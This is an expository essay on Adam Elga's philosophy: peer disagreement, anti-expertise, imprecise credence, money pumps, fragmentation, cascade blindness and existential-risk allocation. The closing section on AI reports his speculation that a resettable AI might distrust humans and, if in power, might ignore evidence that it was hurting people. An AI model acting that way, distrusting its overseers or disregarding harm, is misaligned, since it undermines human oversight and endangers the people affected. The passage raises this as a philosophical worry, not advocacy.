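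Much depends on what you leave out of the judgment. If you included all your evidence and reasoning, the view would reduce to ordinary conditionalization. Separating the circumstances of a disagreement from the reasoning is easy in arithmetic but harder in philosophy, where your reason for finding a conclusion absurd may be the argument in dispute.

### Firm opinions on contested questions

On almost any moral or political question, some people as clever and well informed as you will disagree with you. The equal weight view therefore seems to rule out firm opinions on all such questions. Elga calls this the problem of spinelessness and answers it with the example of Ann and Beth, friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. They have also discussed whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how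 important rights are in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these. So even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion itself, she expects Beth to be wrong about it too. However clever and honest she thinks Beth is, Ann doesn't count her as a peer on this question and needn't give her opinion equal weight.

A critic can reply that Ann is taking her own side for granted on all the related questions, and should set those opinions aside as well. Elga answers that there would then be no fact about how reliable Ann thinks Beth is, because Ann's views about who reasons well in ethics depend on the opinions she has set aside. This protects Ann's convictions, but it means people can't use the view for guidance in the deepest disagreements, where they may need it most. Beth can also dismiss Ann in the same way. Elga even says that if a friend has been wrong often enough about related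 issues, her disagreement should make you more confident, so two people could each leave an argument surer than before.

Elga accepts that the view still requires much more deference than most of us show. If Ann and Beth shared most of their outlook and differed only over abortion and a few closely related questions, Ann might have to give Beth's opinion a lot of weight. If 99 people you count as peers have independently reached a different answer from yours, your own opinion should count for very little.

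### Kelly's case for the original evidence

Thomas Kelly, a colleague with whom Elga taught a graduate course in 2017, rejects the equal weight view. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, he grants that if your thermometer reads 68 degrees and my equally reliable one reads 72, neither of us should favor his own. But people who disagree often have more to go on than a reading. Suppose two jurors hear evidence that strongly supports a guilty verdict. One is 90% confident of guilt, while the other misjudges the evidence and is only 10% confident. If they split the difference, both end up at 50%. They would also end up at 50% if the evidence had strongly supported innocence and the more confident juror had been the one to misjudge it. So on the equal weight view, what they heard in court makes no difference to what they should believe after comparing opinions, even though they both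 still remember it.

Kelly's alternative is the Total Evidence View. *Disagreement* (Feldman and Warfield 2010) summarises it as the view that what you are justified in believing depends on what your total evidence supports. That evidence includes a peer's opinion and everything you had before, so the juror who judged the original evidence correctly may be entitled to stay closer to her original opinion.

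Kelly also describes two people with the same evidence, one with a credence of 0.7 in some hypothesis and the other with a slightly lower one. Both know that both credences are reasonable, so they have no obvious reason to change their minds when they meet. A defender of equal weight can deny that the case is possible by insisting that any body of evidence supports exactly one credence, but this is a very strong claim. Elga says his version doesn't depend on it. Each person consults her own prior opinion, so the two needn't arrive at the same number.

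The horse race is a good case for Elga because afterward each spectator has only an impression of who won. Kelly's view is more attractive in the jury room, where the jurors can go back over the evidence. But Kelly still has to answer the bootstrapping argument. If a juror who judges the evidence correctly may favor her own opinion every time, then after many disagreements she may conclude that she is the better judge, although nobody has checked her verdicts.

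There is also a technical difficulty, which is easiest to see if peers average their credences. Suppose two peers have credences of 0.8 and 0.2 in a claim, and then receive evidence that is four times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. If they average first, they both move to 0.5 and then to 0.8. If they take in the evidence first, they move to about 0.94 and 0.5, which average 0.72. The order shouldn't affect the result. Elga's view doesn't always call for averaging, but Wilson (2010), in *Disagreement, equal weight and commutativity*, argues that Elga's framework has a similar problem.

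### Disagreement about disagreement

Weatherson points out that the equal weight view is itself a philosophical position. Able philosophers reject it, so someone who accepts the view and counts those philosophers as peers should become less confident in it, and may have to stop following it.

In *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010), Elga concedes that this refutes any view on which you should always shift your opinion towards a trusted adviser's. Such a view can give contradictory advice. Suppose the magazine *Consumer Reports* tells its readers to buy toaster X, and also tells them to ignore it and follow *Smart Shopper*, which recommends toaster Y. Readers can't follow all of this advice. Similarly, a rule for handling disagreement might require you to move halfway towards a colleague's forecast and also, because you disagree with her about method, to adopt her rule, which calls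 for a smaller move.

Elga therefore retreats to a partly conciliatory view, on which you should move toward the opinions of people who disagree with you on many subjects, but not on how to respond to disagreement. He defends this exception against the charge of special pleading by comparing the view to a magazine that rates itself first among consumer magazines every year. The magazine can't consistently recommend a toaster while saying that a magazine with the opposite recommendation is better. Any rule for forming opinions has to favor itself in this way.

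The comparison explains why a rule can't recommend a rival over itself, but it gives us no reason to trust the rule. A magazine whose own tests rank a competitor first shouldn't just overrule them. Kelly could claim the same exemption for his view, so Elga's reply removes an objection without supporting his own view. Littlejohn (2020) is more sympathetic and suggests that if the conciliatory view is right, it may be right to be dogmatic about it. This is consistent, though it is odd to give way to clever people on so much else but not on this.

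### Why you can't believe that you are reliably wrong

Elga had already found a limit on self-doubt in *I Can't Believe I'm Stupid* (2005), written with Andy Egan. They distinguish an unreliable faculty, which doesn't track the truth very well, from an anti-reliable one, which tends to be wrong. If your sense of direction is unreliable, you should trust it less. If it is wrong 80% of the time, you should go left whenever it points right. Your considered opinion is then that you should go left, and that opinion is right 80% of the time. So you can rationally believe that one of your faculties is anti-reliable, because you can correct for it, but not that your opinions are still anti-reliable after you have made all your corrections.

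If you know that your credence in a claim is 0.7, your credence that it is false must be 0.3, so you can't think the answer you favor is probably wrong. Egan and Elga prove limits of this kind for whole subjects. One common measure of error, the Brier score, is the squared difference between your credence and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. If your credence is *p*, your expected score is *p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*², which simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*). This is never more than 0.25, the score for a credence of 1/2. If you expect to do worse than that, you should already have changed your opinions.

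Bad memory raises the same puzzle as the pill that makes people misread labels, because your evidence that your memory is bad may itself consist of memories. The solution is also the same. Suppose you start with a credence of 10% that your memory is bad, and then find that you seem to remember dozens of occasions when it failed. If such apparent memories are 50% likely with a bad memory and 1% likely with a good one, your credence that your memory is bad should rise to about 85%, and you needn't assume that any of the remembered failures really happened.

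Bommarito (2010), in *Rationally self-ascribed anti-expertise*, objects that real people can be more rational for believing that they are reliably wrong. The proofs don't rule this out, because they apply only to people whose credences are coherent and who know what those credences are, and most of us meet neither condition.

### The case for imprecise credence

In all these arguments, a single number represents an opinion. In *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp* (2010), Elga describes a stranger who takes things out of a bag: a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a travel-sized tube of toothpaste. Any exact figure for your confidence that the next object will be toothpaste, such as 54% or 18%, seems arbitrary. Many philosophers conclude that you should have an imprecise credence, such as the whole range from 10% to 80%. They think the evidence doesn't support an exact number,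 however much time or brainpower you have.

Elga argues that a perfectly rational person would always have a precise credence, though he allows that the evidence might permit more than one. His argument uses two bets on a claim H, for example that it will rain tomorrow. You know in advance that you will be offered both bets, one immediately after the other, and that your opinion about H won't change in between. You care only about money.

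| Choice | If H is true | If H is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet A only | Lose $10 | Win $15 |
| Bet B only | Win $15 | Lose $10 |
| Both bets | Win $5 | Win $5 |
| Neither bet | $0 | $0 |

It seems irrational to refuse both bets, because taking both would leave you $5 better off whatever the weather. You needn't take both, since someone who is almost certain of rain can expect to do better with Bet B alone. If your credence in H is precise, at least one bet is always worth taking, because Bet A has a positive expected value if your credence is below 60% and Bet B does if it is above 40%. But if your credence is the range from 10% to 80%, each bet has a positive expected value for some numbers in the range and a negative one for others. It is then natural to say that each bet is optional, so you may refuse both.

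A defender of imprecise credence could adopt a stricter rule, such as betting according to the midpoint of the range. A ticket that pays $100 if H is true would then be worth exactly $45 to you. But if the evidence is too thin to support a credence of exactly 45%, it is strange for it to support a price of exactly $45.

Elga also considers rules that connect the two choices. Under one rule, refusing Bet A narrows your range to between 60% and 80%, so you then accept Bet B. But the same rule would make you more confident of rain when you put on a rain poncho, although you have learned nothing about the weather. Under other proposals, refusing Bet A commits you to a plan to accept Bet B, or refusing both bets is an irrational sequence of individually rational choices. Elga thinks a bare rule against breaking plans is no more plausible than one against breaking mirrors. Against both proposals,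 he imagines Sally, who cares only about money and may refuse Bet B if it is the only bet on offer. If she has already refused Bet A, she has the same possible gains and losses from Bet B and the same opinion about the rain, so he sees no reason why she should now have to accept it.

### A rule that survives the two bets

Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich found a rule that Elga had wrongly dismissed. Under this rule, you choose the option whose lowest expected value, across all the probabilities in your range, is highest. Suppose your range is again 10% to 80%. If you have refused Bet A, you will refuse Bet B too, since its lowest expected value is a loss of $7.50. If you have accepted Bet A, you will accept Bet B, because together they guarantee $5, while Bet A alone might have an expected loss of $5. You can foresee this when someone offers you Bet A, so you accept both bets. In *Errata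 for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (2012), Elga concedes that his argument fails against this rule, but notes that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. He also accepts a correction from Sarah Moss, who showed that people who follow the midpoint rule don't always bet as if they had precise credences, which makes that rule look even worse.

Other defenders reject the premise that refusing both bets is irrational. Isaac Levi, as Elga acknowledges, saw no obligation to rely on the same probability in both decisions. A less extreme reply is that the example supports only the weaker principle that someone choosing a plan for both bets in advance shouldn't plan to refuse both. Believers in imprecise credence can accept this, because every probability in the range favors taking both bets over taking neither. They still have to say what, if anything,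 is wrong with Sally if she refuses Bet A and then, considering only the choice in front of her, refuses Bet B. It isn't obvious that anything must be wrong with that second choice, and Elga admits he has no further argument for his premise.

### Paying to avoid information

A money pump is a series of trades that is sure to leave someone worse off. In the classic case, as Gustafsson (2022) explains, you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. You start with A, trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay to get A back. In *Money pumps for agents who are ambiguity-averse or ambiguity-seeking*, Elga and Gustafsson (2026) construct a pump for people who prefer to bet when they know the chances, and for people with the opposite preference. It also works against the rule that survived the two bets.

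Suppose Marta follows that rule. She knows that one urn is half red balls and half black, but only that a second urn of red and black balls is between 20% and 80% red. Someone will draw a ball from each. She values a ticket that pays $100 if the first ball is red at $50, and a ticket that pays $100 if the second is red at $20. If she then learns that the balls match, the two tickets will win in the same cases. If she learns that they don't match, the first ball is red exactly when the second is black. Either way, she will value both tickets at $20. So she prefers the first ticket now, but can foresee that she won't once she learns whether the balls match.

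Marta owns the known-urn ticket but owes $1 on it. She can pay another dollar to lock it in now. Otherwise she will learn whether the balls match and can then swap the ticket and its debt for the unknown-urn ticket. She knows she would swap after the news, since the unknown-urn ticket would be worth $20 to her and her own only $19 after the debt. Today, the unknown-urn ticket is worth only $20 to her, while her own would be worth $48 after the debt and the dollar to lock it in. So she pays the dollar, although she could have kept her ticket for nothing by turning down every offer.

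The general proof assumes that the agent can rank all her options consistently, that she ignores possibilities her evidence has ruled out, and that a small enough penalty won't reverse a preference. It makes no assumption about how to represent uncertain opinions. If she still prefers the known-urn ticket for red after learning that the balls don't match, she must prefer the unknown urn when betting on black, because the known-urn ticket for red now wins in the same cases as the unknown-urn ticket for black. The same pump then works with the black tickets.

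This proof doesn't cover people who can't rank all their options, though Gustafsson has separate arguments against them. Elga and Gustafsson also grant that losing money this way shows irrationality only if one can answer the many objections to that inference. Marta could avoid the loss by deciding in advance to keep the known-urn ticket and sticking to that decision after the news. To say that she can't rationally do this, Elga needs his claim about Sally, that a past plan gives no reason to act against one's present preferences.

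## Limited reasoners, existential risk and remarks on AI

Like Marta, the bettor in the money pump, most of the people in Elga's arguments never forget anything or make mistakes in logic. But he has also written, mainly with co-authors, about people who can't recall what they know, fail to see what follows from it, or misjudge risks.

### Knowing something for one purpose but not another

In *Fragmentation and information access*, Elga and Rayo (2019) use the example of a man called Jack to argue that a list of his beliefs can't explain what he does. Jack has a neighbour he rarely sees, Beatrice Ogden in apartment 23-H. If you ask him how he knows Beatrice Ogden, he immediately says that she's the person in 23-H, but if you ask him who lives in 23-H, he can't tell you. If he believes that Beatrice lives in 23-H, he should be able to answer both questions, and if he doesn't, he should be unable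 to answer either.

Their alternative is an access table, which pairs each kind of situation with the information a person can use in it. In Jack's table, the fact about 23-H appears in the row for finding an apartment from a name, but not in the row for finding a name from an apartment. A phone book sorted by name has the same limitation, because it lists everyone's number but is little use for finding out who has a given number.

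A critic may worry that a table with narrow enough rows would just list everything Jack does and explain nothing. Elga and Rayo reply that the rows should be narrow enough to capture most of his behavior but broad enough to describe it systematically. This leaves a lot to the theorist's judgment. They add that the table doesn't describe how Jack's brain stores information, so psychologists still have to explain why he can answer one question and not the other.

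The same idea helps with a problem in decision theory. In *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021), Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless Watson solves a hard logic problem by noon. Seconds before noon, Watson learns that the answer is on a note within easy reach. It would obviously be reasonable for him to look at it. But standard decision theory gives every logical truth a probability of 1, so it treats Watson as already certain of the answer and implies that looking at the note would waste effort.

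If we simply drop the requirement that Watson respect all entailments, he could be more confident that it is sunny and windy than that it is sunny. Requiring him to respect only obvious entailments doesn't work either. Whenever A obviously entails B, his credence in B would have to be at least as high as his credence in A. A long proof may consist entirely of obvious steps, so his credence in its last line would have to be at least as high as his credence in its first, however surprising the entailment between them.

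Elga and Rayo instead give Watson several credence functions, one for each row of his access table. He acts on the one for his current situation. That function has to reflect the obvious logical connections only between sentences he is attending to. Thinking moves his attention to new sentences. Suppose one of Moriarty's associates offers him a £5 bet that pays £100 if a long sentence about the weather is true. At first Watson thinks it might well be true. Then he works through its parts and finds that the first amounts to "it is sunny", the second means that it isn't both sunny and windy, and the third amounts to "it is windy". He conditionalizes on what he notices at each step, until his credence in the whole sentence is 0 and he declines the bet. He can also use expected utility to decide whether to think about the sentence and which part to start with.

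Elga and Rayo call this a toy model. It leaves out forgetting, and it can still require more than people can manage. Dogramaci gave them the example of a poker player who is attending to "the card is an ace" and "the card is a heart". Under the model, she must see at once that the probability of an ace or a heart is 16/52, since one of the 4 aces is also one of the 13 hearts. Choosing what to think about may also take thought, which threatens a regress that Elga and Rayo don't claim to have solved. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers fragmentation a crude simplification, but he prefers it to the idea that a chess player who overlooks a checkmate believes in an impossible situation where the move was safe.

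### Cascade blindness

Elga and Oppenheimer's *The Policy Consequences of Cascade Blindness* reports three experiments on whether people see the danger in pooling spare capacity. Fire services, power companies and banks all need spare capacity for days when demand is unusually high, and they can manage with less if they help each other out. But a power plant that takes on a failed neighbor's customers may fail too and pass on an even larger load. Pooling prevents many small failures and makes spare capacity look like waste, while the risk of a large failure goes unnoticed until one happens.

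Players ran a power company with plants in ten cities. Each round, they saw the likely range of demand and decided how much power to produce. Power cost $5 per megawatt-hour to produce and sold for $7. If demand exceeded a plant's supply, the plant crashed, earned nothing and incurred a $5,000 penalty. Half the players had independent plants. The others had linked plants, where 20% of the demand from crashed plants moved to those still running and could crash them too. In the first experiment, players with independent plants made about $262,000 on average, while those with linked plants lost about $70,000. The whole system failed 73 times with linked plants and twice with independent ones.

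Players with linked plants might have been taking bigger risks on purpose. To check this, Elga and Oppenheimer ran a second experiment with 307 people and moved only 12% of the demand. As they adjusted their capacity, some players saw a graph of how many plants were likely to fail, while others saw a graph of their likely profits.

| Information shown | Average earnings, independent plants | Average earnings, linked plants |
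|---|---|---|
| No graph | $628,962 | $205,968 |
| Likely failures | $766,134 | $563,323 |
| Likely profits | $819,886 | $802,155 |
| Best strategy (estimate) | about $829,000 | about $830,000 |

The profit graph nearly eliminated the gap, so the players who did badly without it had probably misjudged the risk. In the third experiment, where 119 people played for real money, those with linked plants lost about $185,000 of game money on average in the first round. By the tenth they were doing about as well as the others. But they had learned by crashing the system, and the manager of a real power grid can't learn that way.

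Elga and Oppenheimer chose the prices, penalties and number of plants arbitrarily, and they don't claim that every pooled system is dangerous. They recommend larger safety margins, limits on pooling, and circuit breakers that disconnect the remaining units before everything fails. They also advise managers to find out which units would have failed without help from the others.

In April 2020, when New York was close to running out of ventilators for Covid-19 patients, Elga and Oppenheimer applied these ideas to hospitals in *Why We Don't Have Enough Backup Ventilators* (Route Fifty, 2020). Lending ventilators works well in a local crisis, but in a pandemic Boston and Philadelphia may run short themselves if they send theirs to New York. Elga and Oppenheimer blamed bad policy decisions most, but also pointed to a conflict of interest between hospitals. A hospital that keeps spare ventilators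 pays for all of them, while others can save money by keeping fewer and borrowing in an emergency, so even a director who understood cascades perfectly might still buy too few. The experiments don't bear on this conflict, because each player ran the whole system alone.

### Why survival chances multiply

*People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths 2025) studies how people divide money between efforts to reduce several threats to humanity's survival. Unlike with most risks, avoiding a second disaster hardly matters if the first has already caused extinction. Humanity has to survive every threat, so if the threats are independent, its overall chance of survival is the product of its chances of surviving each one.

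Suppose that humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one threat and a 40% chance of surviving another. You can spend your budget on raising the 4% to 9% or the 40% to 80%. The first option is better, even though the second looks much better, because the first multiplies humanity's chance of surviving both threats by 2.25 and the second only doubles it. If you can also split the budget, and each chance rises in proportion to what you spend on it, it is best to spend 60% on the first threat and 40% on the second.

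| Share spent on first and second threat | Chance of surviving the first | Chance of surviving the second | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 4% | 40% | 1.6% |
| 0 and 1 | 4% | 80% | 3.2% |
| 1 and 0 | 9% | 40% | 3.6% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 6.5% | 60% | 3.9% |
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 7% | 56% | 3.92% |

The general solution depends on *sᵢ*, the chance of surviving risk *i* if you spend nothing on it, and the risk's addressability *aᵢ*, which is how much each unit of money raises that chance. If you spend *vᵢ*, the chance becomes *sᵢ* + *aᵢvᵢ*. Elga and colleagues call the ratio *sᵢ*/*aᵢ* the risk's complacency, *cᵢ*. A low value means the risk deserves more money, because survival is unlikely or easy to improve.

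The chance of surviving risk *i* equals *aᵢ*(*cᵢ* + *vᵢ*). You can't change the addressabilities, so you should make the product of the terms *cᵢ* + *vᵢ* as large as possible. Their sum is fixed too, since it is the total complacency plus the budget. A product of numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, just as a rectangle with a fixed perimeter has the largest area when it is a square. If you divide a budget *T* among *k* risks whose average complacency is *c̄*, each should therefore get

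*vᵢ* = *T*/*k* + (*c̄* − *cᵢ*).

This is an equal share of the budget, plus or minus the difference between the risk's complacency and the average. To find *k*, you count up from the risk with the lowest complacency and include as many as you can while the formula still gives each a positive amount, and the rest get nothing.

In the example, the complacencies are 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 and 0.40/0.40 = 1, which average 0.9. With a budget of 1, the first threat gets 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6 and the second gets 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4. With a budget of 0.2 or less, all of it should go to the first threat.

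### How people divided the money

Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to imagine running an organization that works to reduce existential risk. Participants divided $100 million among three risks to minimize the probability that any of the disasters would happen. Each person did six of 120 different tasks. Of about 3,600 people recruited, the analysis includes the 2,072 who completed the experiment and passed an attention check.

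The instructions came in three versions. One group of 783 people read how much the money would reduce the probability of each disaster. Another 797 read how much it would increase the probability of avoiding each one. The remaining 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that probability, which would be 2.25 and 2 in the example above. In this third group, 59% failed the attention check, compared with about a third in each of the other groups, although the added information should have made the problem easier.

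In the first group, participants spread the money too evenly. Entropy, a measure of evenness, can be at most about 1.10 for three risks. It averaged 0.83 for the best allocations and 1.03 for the participants' allocations. The paper describes this as a bias in mean allocations, and averaging the choices of people who favor different risks would also make them look more even.

Participants also gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. To measure this, Elga and colleagues fitted a simple rule that gives one weight to the chance of survival and another to addressability. The rule comes closest to the best allocations with a weight of 3.63 on survival and 2.98 on addressability. For the first group's choices, the weights were 0.97 and 2.39, so people responded fairly well to how much their money could achieve but much too little to how low the chance of survival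 already was. They weren't simply adding up the survival chances, because then they should have put everything into the most addressable risk.

The other two versions didn't help, as the weight on survival chances was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. The average allocations correlated strongly across all three versions (0.83 to 0.90). The three shares in every task sum to 1, so the mean allocations have to be equal, and the reported paired t-tests showing no difference between them add nothing.

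Elga and colleagues suggest that decision makers should compare complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on overall risk, instead of judging projects one at a time. They didn't test this, but it is plausible because the profit graph worked in the power company game. They note that policymakers might choose differently from the public, that other wordings might work better, and that they don't know why people used these shortcuts. They also assumed that each extra dollar does as much good as the last, which is rarely true. A poor allocation doesn't always lower the chance of survival by much. In the example with two threats, an even split gives a 3.9% chance, almost as good as the best possible.

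### When every risk is small

Elga posted a summary of the study on the Effective Altruism Forum, where a commenter called Vasco objected to its example task. The task's three disasters had probabilities of 98%, 91% and 57%, which left humanity with less than a 0.1% chance of survival. Vasco thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100%. In that case, the total risk falls by nearly the sum of the reductions in each risk, and you can just spend the money wherever it buys the largest reduction.

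Elga agreed that the effect makes very little difference when every risk is close to zero, and noted that Toby Ord had made the same point in *The Precipice*. For somewhat larger risks, Elga calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one threat and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small improvement in the first chance raises the overall chance of survival 10% more than an equal improvement in the second. If the first chance is 80%, the difference is about 24%. He called the difference modest when the chances of survival are above 90%.

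This makes the study less relevant to anyone who thinks all the risks are small. For them, neglecting baseline survival chances matters little, but spreading money too evenly could still be a mistake. If returns don't diminish and the budget can make only a small difference, the formula usually assigns the whole budget to the most addressable risk. Diminishing returns would be a reason to spread the money out.

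### Remarks on AI

Elga has said little in public about artificial intelligence. His Princeton University page lists no publications about it, and a web search found no extended statement of his views. Elga and colleagues mention "runaway artificial intelligence", pandemics, bioweapons and asteroids as possible existential risks, but don't estimate how likely runaway AI is.

Elga had been teaching courses on extreme risk since 2010, and in autumn 2023 he and Calvin Baker taught one on longtermism, roughly the view that improving the far future should be a moral priority. Open Philanthropy supported the course with a development grant, according to Baker's post *New Princeton course on longtermism* (2023). One of the 11 weeks on the posted reading list was about AI. Students were to read Joe Carlsmith's argument that power-seeking AI systems could be an existential risk, and an article by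 Seth Lazar and others questioning whether avoiding extinction from AI is an urgent priority.

Elga's most direct comments on AI came in the last two minutes of the interview with Carroll, who had asked about the argument that we probably live in a computer simulation. Elga said that the argument worried him much as Boltzmann brains do. He then asked listeners to take the point of view of an AI that people can reset to any earlier state, and said that such an AI should be very cautious about assuming that it is on its first run. He didn't spell out the reasoning, but his indifference principle suggests one argument. If people had run the AI 100 times from the same saved state and every run seemed the same from the inside, its credence that this was the first run should be 1/100.

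Elga said that maybe AI shouldn't trust us, though we usually ask whether we should trust it. Carroll thought it obviously shouldn't, but Elga found the question trickier, because an AI with so much reason to doubt its situation might end up trusting nothing, like someone who suspects she is a Boltzmann brain, and fall back on a very cautious starting opinion. If such a creature is in power, he said, "think about how dangerous that is." He didn't say what it might do, but it might ignore good evidence that its actions were hurting people, or be too unsure of its situation to act at all.
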